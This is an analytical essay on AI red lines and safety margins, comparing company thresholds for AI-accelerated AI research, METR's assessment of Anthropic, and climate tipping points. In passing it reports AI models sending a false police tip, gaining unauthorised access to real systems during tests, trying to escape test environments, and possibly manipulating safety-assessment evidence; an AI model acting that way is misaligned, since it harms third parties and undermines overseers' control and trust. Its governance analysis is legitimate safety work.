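The ICRC warns that patterns in the development and use of autonomous weapons may become "difficult to reverse". Military reliance is one way this could happen. An army that replaces human operators with autonomous drones loses the trained people, the communication links and eventually the officers who know how to fight without the drones. Rebuilding all this might take years, and an army at war would be unlikely to try, but it would still be possible.

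Cheap systems could also spread beyond governments' reach. The software that lets a drone recognise a person can be copied at almost no cost and installed on a commercial aircraft. The ICRC expects that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify such weapons. A later treaty would still bind armies, but it could not remove the copies already in circulation. In August 2026, Guterres and the ICRC's president urged governments to set limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control".

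An arms race could leave every country armed even if they all regretted it. Suppose each country would prefer that nobody had autonomous weapons that target people, but would rather have them than face a rival that does. If being first brings little advantage, a world without the weapons is stable, because a country that acquires them only leads its rivals to do the same. A world where every country has them is also stable, because giving them up alone is dangerous. These are like the two stable states on either side of a climate tipping point, and returning to a world without the weapons would require many countries to disarm together. If being first brings a large advantage, a world without the weapons is stable only if other countries can detect and punish any country that acquires them.

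Countries can also abandon a ban after accepting it. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, as Al-Monitor notes. They had gone without these mines for years before a threat from a country outside the treaty changed their minds. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the United States and Russia refused to join would face the same pressure from the start.

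Of the three changes, the spread of cheap systems comes closest to a point of no return, because governments could not undo it even if they all agreed to. Reliance and an arms race depend on political choices, which a war or a change of government can alter in either direction. The fall in landmine casualties shows that a ban can still save many lives after the weapon has spread, even if the largest armies keep it.

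## Company thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs as a multiple of an earlier rate of progress, which is the closest equivalent in AI to a climate limit in degrees. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, but its policy did not require it to stop.

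### Why each gain leaves less time to react

A better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and the next one helps them more. Suppose that the first generation of models takes 12 months to build, and that each generation halves the time needed for the one after. The next three take six months, three months and about six weeks, and all later ones arrive within 24 months of the start. Suppose also that governments need nine months to respond. They will be ready when the third generation appears if they start when the first does, but if they wait for the second, every generation will have arrived before they can act.

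Real research would run into limits long before that. Experiments take time, chips are scarce, and good ideas become harder to find. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. If improvements become harder to find by more than the extra help from AI can offset, progress slows down even when AI does most of the work. But even without running away completely, progress can cause a point of no return if it stays faster than people can respond for long enough.

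People might also lose track of what they were building. Today's models occasionally behave in ways that their developers did not intend. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that such faults could "compound as the models build their successors", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article also predicts that the time between advances will shrink from months to seconds, which ignores how long training and experiments take. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises a more plausible problem. Once AI does most AI research, it may also do much of the research behind safety assessments, and it may be able to manipulate the evidence. People would then have less time to act and less reason to trust the assessments.

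Of the 25 researchers, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them thought it would make the other risks worse by bringing them all sooner.

### What the three companies wrote

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used it for its comparison in July 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published newer versions of theirs this year. Google DeepMind's latest is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

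| Company and date | Central wording | Speed-up | For how long | Does expecting it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | 2 times | Two years' progress in one year | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | 5 times | "Several months" | No |
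| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated | Not stated | No |

In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would mean two such gains in one year, or 81-fold. Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. By June 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but that alone could not show that the company had reached its threshold.

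Anthropic also requires that the doubling plausibly comes from automated research rather than more staff or chips. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a second threshold for full automation. Anthropic's models would reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind's models would reach it if they could do the work of any of the company's teams that improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

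Anthropic has changed its wording twice since February 2026. The February version set the threshold at compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of researchers. In July it made the threshold harder to reach. Progress must still be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, but now it must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

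The July change deals with the case where AI contributes a great deal but only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. Overall progress would then be steady, and Anthropic sees no strong reason to expect it to speed up. That is a fair point if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but AI could still be doing most of the research, and people could be losing their understanding of it, while the pace looked normal. The company was also already close to the threshold when it made the change. It had reported in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out having crossed an older version of its research threshold, and that the assessment relied on more subjective judgements than it liked.

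Google DeepMind avoids such problems by not giving a number, but this means nobody outside the company can tell whether it has reached the threshold, because a 30 per cent speed-up and a tripling could both be "substantial".

Neither company has to stop at its threshold. Anthropic plans much stronger security, complete records of important development work, deeper tests of how its models behave and an outside review. It also sets out what every developer at this level should be able to show, including that its models do not have dangerous goals. But it does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors. Google DeepMind requires an acceptable level of risk before it releases such a model or puts it to risky internal use,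 but not before it develops the model further, which is a large gap because the danger comes from further development.

### Safety buffers and early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to notice when a model is nearing a dangerous capability. Its testers run "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and extra computing power to see what it could do in a well-designed system. The company sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. The gap between the two, its safety buffer, should be wide enough that no model can cross it before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts estimate how far it is from the dangerous level, and the company draws up a response.

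This is a safety margin in the sense used for the climate, but it includes a rule for adjusting to faster change, which the 2°C limit never had. If AI progress accelerates, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the alert threshold, because the same buffer lasts half as long when progress is twice as fast.

Google DeepMind does not publish the size of the buffer. If an alert goes off and the company decides that the model is still far from danger, it may move the alert. This makes sense after a false alarm, but it lets the company reduce a buffer that it set itself. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower "tracked" levels that the company added in April 2026, but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little external accountability.

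A further difficulty with research automation is that a model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold once the company *has used* it to speed up progress, so the alert warns of something that people can confirm only afterwards. However, besides running tests, the company can look at how fast its own research is going, which outsiders cannot do.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold margin in the scale of training between the models it tested and the dangerous level. If that scale grew ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's own example, the margin would last about ten months, or about five at twice that pace. The company removed the requirement in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict what a scaled-up model would be able to do. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, to give its teams time for better tests.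 Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Now that progress is about twice as fast, there is a good case for them.

### A common threshold

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds, which makes the thresholds hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted. They propose that a company has crossed it when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

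They chose these numbers because they make the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds equal in one respect. Let r be the normal amount of progress in a year. A company that doubles its pace for a year gains an extra

(2r − r) × 1 = r

while a company that works at five times the normal pace for m months gains an extra

(5r − r) × m/12 = r × m/3

The two are equal when m is 3. Either way, the company ends up one year further ahead than it would otherwise have been.

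The thresholds are still not interchangeable. A company that kept up four times the normal pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to and each could tighten. They also leave out Anthropic's provision for progress that a company expects but has not yet observed.

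The test measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index's makers can keep adding harder benchmarks, so models do not reach the top of the scale. The test divides the gain in score between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compares the result with the company's normal rate. If the releases are less than three months apart, it uses an earlier model for the comparison. The normal rate has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If that period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the normal rate too, and the test might never detect the acceleration.

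### The calculation for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its ability to find security flaws. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two months old, so Anterola and colleagues went back one more model, to Claude Opus 4.5.

| Comparison | Scores | Days between releases | Points per year | Multiple of normal rate |
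|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rate: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

The middle row is the one that counts:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points per year

43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.7

Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a chart, but an error of a point or two would not change this conclusion.

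A ratio of 2.7 is well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though it covers less than five months and a single large jump. The ratio also does not measure how much of the jump came from AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company had used much more computing power. They would accept the test even if that were unknown, since faster progress makes other risks worse whatever causes it.

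### Why the test fires late

The test measures how quickly people and older models produced the newest model. Mythos Preview's effect on the pace of research would therefore appear only in its successors' scores. By the time a score shows a fivefold speed-up, the company already has a model that could speed up the next step even more.

The three-month minimum adds to the delay. A company moving at five times its normal pace makes 15 months of normal progress before the test can detect the speedup. Averaging can also hide a late surge. If progress ran at the normal rate for two months and at ten times that rate in the third, the average would be four times the normal rate, too low to trigger the test when the pace was most dangerous. The ten-year average of global temperature also lags, but the climate changes little in the meantime.

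Release dates are also a problem because companies use their models internally before releasing them. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best research models to themselves. A company could also postpone a release to lengthen the interval between releases and lower its measured rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors might then have to measure models before release.

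They see the test's lateness as an advantage for a minimum standard, because a company can hardly object to a line it crosses only when acceleration is beyond doubt. The test is therefore suitable for confirming that a dangerous acceleration has happened, but a guardrail has to give warning earlier.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other things, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

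In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "not yet" gave readers the false impression that the speedup was clearly below 2.

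METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They published their results on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

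| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the redacted evidence were unsure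 how to interpret much of it.

The 1.9 figure also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A year at 1.9 times the normal pace gives Anthropic about 0.9 years of extra progress, almost as much as three months at five times the normal pace would. Yet it would not have crossed the common threshold, because the ratio never came near five.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

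Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models and overall rate of progress it expected, not on what it had observed in its current models.

Anthropic's policy allowed this, and the words "or expect" are the most useful part of its threshold. They let the company raise the alarm before the acceleration has fully happened, as a government might act on a forecast of warming before the warming is measured. The drawback is that Anthropic makes the forecast itself and could as easily have expected less. Its public position went from "not yet" to "met" between August and November, and most of the evidence that might explain the change is secret.

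Some commentators draw much stronger conclusions. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year if the trend continues. Both call the extrapolation naive. It rests on about a year of faster progress at one company, and the central estimate of 2 has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is wide enough to allow very different outcomes.

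### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

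On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, nevertheless said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The statements are compatible if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, which is the case that Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July. They are also compatible if the situation changed between October and late November. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Google DeepMind's framework gives no number and there is no outside assessment like METR's.

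The two companies may be at different stages. If so, a limit based on each company's own pace would restrain the one that accelerated first and leave its rivals free to catch up. That would give every company a reason to measure its progress cautiously.

### Six weeks that bought two or three days

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

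Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, so much of the work for the next model could go ahead while the large training run waited. The delay did not apply to other companies.

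The delay may still matter more than two or three days suggests, because six weeks of better security could make a great difference if someone would otherwise have stolen the model. But it gained governments almost no time, which shows that the length of a pause in one activity is a poor measure of how much it slows the work as a whole.

Amodei announced a smaller measure that acts directly on the feedback. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. That is about a tenth of the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and it would be nearly half of a one-month interval. A fixed wait therefore takes up more of each generation as progress speeds up, much as the WBGU's limit on the rate of warming tightened as the temperature rose. The wait would have to apply to every leading company to slow the field.

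### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The sample was not random. One researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers into categories, so the study is better evidence of the arguments people make than of how many experts hold each view.

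The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Anthropic's threshold would come close to that definition, although it prohibits nothing. The researchers disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea for automated research, and even supporters saw practical problems. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

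One objection is that these red lines are hard to define. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and a line that is easy to check, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. A forecaster at a nonprofit thought that the more concrete a red line became, "the more decoupled" it would be from the risk. Anthropic's two revisions in five months support this. One participant also noted that software has long helped to improve software, since even a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, makes other programs faster. Limits on the rate of progress partly avoid this difficulty because they apply to the result rather than the method.

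Others doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. A researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some feared it would require unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control.

The researchers also worried that a line that comes too early could block useful work, and that one that comes too late would be useless. One company researcher thought AI might automate AI research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", which would make any limit chosen now look silly. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold while posing little risk of catastrophe. But a line with a safety margin is supposed to be reached while the risk is still low. Being early does only modest harm if the line first triggers outside inspection and preparation, with a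 ban only at a higher level.

The details that would show the public how AI speeds up research are often ones a rival could copy. Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence because it might have helped competitors to accelerate. Inspectors bound to secrecy can still review such evidence, as METR's staff did, but everyone else then has to trust their judgment of how close the threshold is.

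## How far before an AI point of no return a line must sit

A limit is far enough from a danger if people who notice that someone has crossed it can still stop in time, even if they have misjudged where the danger begins. This gives a simple sum:

margin = growth rate × response time + measurement error + uncertainty about where the danger lies

The first term in the margin is how much further warming or AI capability goes while people respond. The second allows for readings that are too low. The third is the gap between the best estimate of the point of no return and the lowest plausible estimate. Adding all three is cautious, because the full margin is needed only if both errors are as large as possible at once. Better measurement cannot remove the first term, because growth during the response isn't an error.

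### How long a response takes

People first have to detect the crossing, then decide what to do, and then do it.

Months can pass before people outside an AI company learn what its model has done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable. The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating, so the company may have noticed the tip sooner.

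Automatic monitoring can be much faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It helps only with behaviour it can recognise, on systems Anthropic controls. Somebody has to test for new abilities to find them, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of its standard evaluations takes one to two weeks or more.

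Decisions take longest when a government has to pass a law first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. A government that already has the legal power can act much sooner. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill by three members of the US House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary order a halt almost as soon as it became law. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A line with a safety margin is meant to be reached before the danger is immediate, so the commerce secretary might not be able to use the power when it would help most.

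Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began one year after the Act entered into force, but the Commission could enforce them only two years after that same date.

Even those dates assume that the necessary methods will be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework for American AI rules and found that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Simpler steps can be quick. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

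Adding 81 days, 39 months and two years gives about five and a half years. If the law, the tests and the inspectors were all in place beforehand, a government might need only six weeks, two each for testing, deciding and enforcing. The six-week figure is only illustrative, but it is a useful lower case for the calculations.

### The margin for warming

Human-induced warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade. The IPCC's timetable for 1.5°C has carbon dioxide emissions reaching net zero around 2050, which is 24 years away. If warming continued at its present rate until then and stopped, the first term would be:

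0.27 × 2.4 = 0.65°C

Emissions would have to fall along the way, so the real figure should be lower. If the rate of warming declined steadily to zero, the world would warm by half as much, about 0.32°C.

Uncertainty about where the tipping points lie is mostly larger. In the 2022 assessment, the best estimate is above the bottom of its range by 0.7°C for Greenland, 2.6°C for the Atlantic circulation and 0.5°C for West Antarctica. All three gaps exceed 0.32°C, and all but West Antarctica's exceed 0.65°C. Measurement error is smaller than any of these figures, at about 0.13°C for a single year.

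For Greenland, the lower estimate of the first term gives a margin of 0.32 + 0.13 + 0.7 = 1.15°C. The best estimate of the threshold is 1.5°C, so the limit should have been about 0.35°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The world had already warmed by twice that when governments held their first climate conference in Berlin in 1995.

That result is too strict because it requires warming to stop before it reaches the lowest plausible threshold. Governments could reduce the margin by the amount of temporary overshoot an ice sheet can survive, so a limit with no safety margin in degrees might still save much of the ice.

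### The margin for AI

METR's time horizon is widely used as AI's substitute for a temperature reading. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. A two-hour time horizon means that the agent has about an even chance at tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

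METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that an early 2026 update found a much faster trend since 2024, with horizons growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to another benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. Four months is a reasonable figure between the two.

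The pace could slow down or speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because limits on computing power would constrain one recent source of improvement. But METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would double every two months.

With a doubling time of d months, capability grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup> during a response of t months:

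| Response time | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 81 days, as with the police tip | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 18 months, as in the draft SAFE AI Act | 23 times | 512 times |
| Two years, as with enforcement of the EU's AI Act | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Over the full five and a half years, the factor would be about 90,000 even at the slower pace. Nobody can plan for a factor that large, so a government that starts writing a law only after the line is crossed effectively has no margin.

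The other two terms, response time and measurement error, are easiest to add if everything is counted in doublings. An 18-month response spans 4.5 doublings at the slower pace. The WeirdML estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 37.7 hours, with a range of 21.6 to 62.4, so the measurement error is about 0.8 of a doubling either way.

Nobody has a good figure for the third term. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor might fail and giving each step a probability. AI systems do too many different things, in too many settings, for anyone to list their possible failures in the same way. European rules call for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is.

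We therefore have to assume the third term. Suppose our best guess is that the danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, but that it might begin two doublings earlier, at 250 hours. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

| Response time | Doubling time | Margin in doublings | Margin in months | Where the line must sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4 months | 3.1 | 13 | 113 hours |
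| 18 months | 4 months | 7.3 | 29 | 6 hours |
| Six weeks | 2 months | 3.5 | 7 | 89 hours |
| 18 months | 2 months | 11.8 | 24 | 17 minutes |

On the WeirdML scale, GPT-4 passed 17 minutes in June 2023, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 6 hours in September 2024. A government that needs 18 months to respond would therefore have had to draw its line at models that now look primitive. A government that could respond in six weeks could set the line at three times the level of Claude Opus 4.6, but at a four-month doubling time, models would have passed that level by about August 2026.

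Uncertainty about the threshold is the largest part of the margin for Greenland, but for AI the largest part is the response time, if the response takes 18 months. Cutting the response time to six weeks would reduce the margin by about 4.2 doublings, more than removing both the measurement error and the assumed uncertainty. Preparing the response in advance would therefore help more than better research on where the danger lies, though that research would still be useful.

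When AI improves faster, the line must sit at a lower level of capability, but developers reach it closer in time to the danger because they pass through the two doublings of uncertainty sooner. A government that measures the margin only in months might conclude that it needs less room.

Slowing capability growth would also shrink the first term. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow. With a doubling time of eight months, capability would grow by a factor of 4.8 during an 18-month response, instead of 23.

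### What the doubling time misses

The tests become unreliable before models reach the dangerous level. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so it could not tell whether a model had crossed a line at 113 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To calibrate a 113-hour task, METR would have to pay several skilled people for almost three weeks each. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, a third of the WeirdML figure for the same model. The scales are not interchangeable, so a treaty would have to specify which one it uses.

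The same article shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. It had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as a high estimate. But a time horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every four months, would reach nearly 70 hours by December.

Progress also comes in jumps. On the WeirdML benchmark, the leading model's time horizon rose from 1.9 to 6.2 hours between June and September 2024, which is about eight months of growth at the usual trend. A line set only three months of trend growth before the point of no return would have failed, so the margin should also cover the largest jump a single new model might make.

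Public measurements leave out many models. METR tests the models it has time for, and its latest published list has no result for three recent ones, including GPT-5.5. Models that companies don't release are a bigger gap. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an internal research model was among those that gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A government that tracked only released models would not have known this one existed.

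Time horizons can also overstate the danger. METR's tasks are tidy and have clear goals, and agents do worse at messier work. Skill at software tasks differs from the ability to escape or resist removal. A time horizon can help inspectors decide how often to test for those abilities, but it cannot replace the tests.

### The cases side by side

The same sum applies to each of the limits, but with very different entries:

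| Case | What people can measure | Knowledge of the threshold | Response time | Is a temporary overshoot possible? | Who can cross it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming and the ice sheets | Global temperature, to about 0.1°C | A range at least 2°C wide | Decades | Possibly, for a century or so | No country |
| Warming and coral reefs | The same | A range of about half a degree | Decades | Hardly | No country |
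| Self-replicating AI | Success rates in tests | Unknown | Weeks, if the power to halt a model already exists | Not once copies survive attempts to remove them | One developer, or anyone with a capable open-weight model |
| Autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, area and time, but no single scale | Gradual and partly political | Years | For armies, yes, but not for cheap systems that have spread | One army or armed group |
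| AI that speeds up AI research | The rate of progress, roughly | Unknown | Weeks for a company, years for a new law | Only while people can still follow and slow the work | One leading company |

AI red lines are harder to hold than climate limits because, as the last column shows, the fastest developer sets the pace of AI, whereas warming depends on all countries together. The margin before an AI point of no return therefore has to be large enough for that developer's growth rate.

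Coral reefs are the closest climate parallel to self-replicating AI because both can change faster than people can respond. But repeated bleaching was a visible warning for decades, while there may be no warning outside of tests before an AI model escapes.

### Yellow lines

One way to gain time is to set a warning line before the red one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a "yellow line". Models below it would need only basic tests, while those above it would need stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that they are safe.

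Their proposal starts from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Ideally, both increase together along a 45-degree line. The red lines from Beijing lie towards the bottom right, where systems are very capable but not very safe, and the yellow line comes shortly before them. A developer can therefore move away from the red lines by making its systems either safer or less capable.

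The weakness is that the graph has no units. Stretching either axis would change the line's angle, so 45 degrees has no definite meaning until somebody decides how to measure safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare capability with people's capacity to control it, and also note that neither has an agreed measure.

Koessler and colleagues cite a rule used by British nuclear regulators, who treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The hundredfold gap between these thresholds is in effect a yellow zone. The two warming limits proposed in 1990, 1°C and 2°C, left a similar zone between them.

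The margin sum suggests putting the red line where a prepared government can still stop a developer in time, and the yellow line where an unprepared government has to start preparing. In the invented example with a four-month doubling time, the red line is at 113 hours and the yellow line is at 6 hours. They are about 17 months apart, roughly the time a government needs to prepare. Crossing the yellow line should therefore oblige governments to pass the emergency law, build the tests, place inspectors in the companies or make similar preparations. If it produces only a warning, governments will still be unprepared when a developer reaches the red line, which will be too high for them to act in time.

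### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

A regulator could also limit the risk itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether the regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a deadline for each advance in capability. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the deadlines are meant to keep a rival from taking the lead.

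Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The model's main numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan notes that others expect much less danger. One group of forecasters gives a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10 per cent.

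In the model, the risk at any moment is:

risk per month = (h + k × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given ability, and k × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the risk. A pause removes the second danger but not the first, so a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds to the total risk.

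The ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or roughly 5 per cent in total. Just having the final model in use without any safety knowledge would carry 57 times that risk, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. That would take a laboratory about 17.2 months if it used all its computing power for safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. The promises therefore cannot all be kept if safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. No schedule can avoid this, because the calculation already allows the fastest possible learning throughout.

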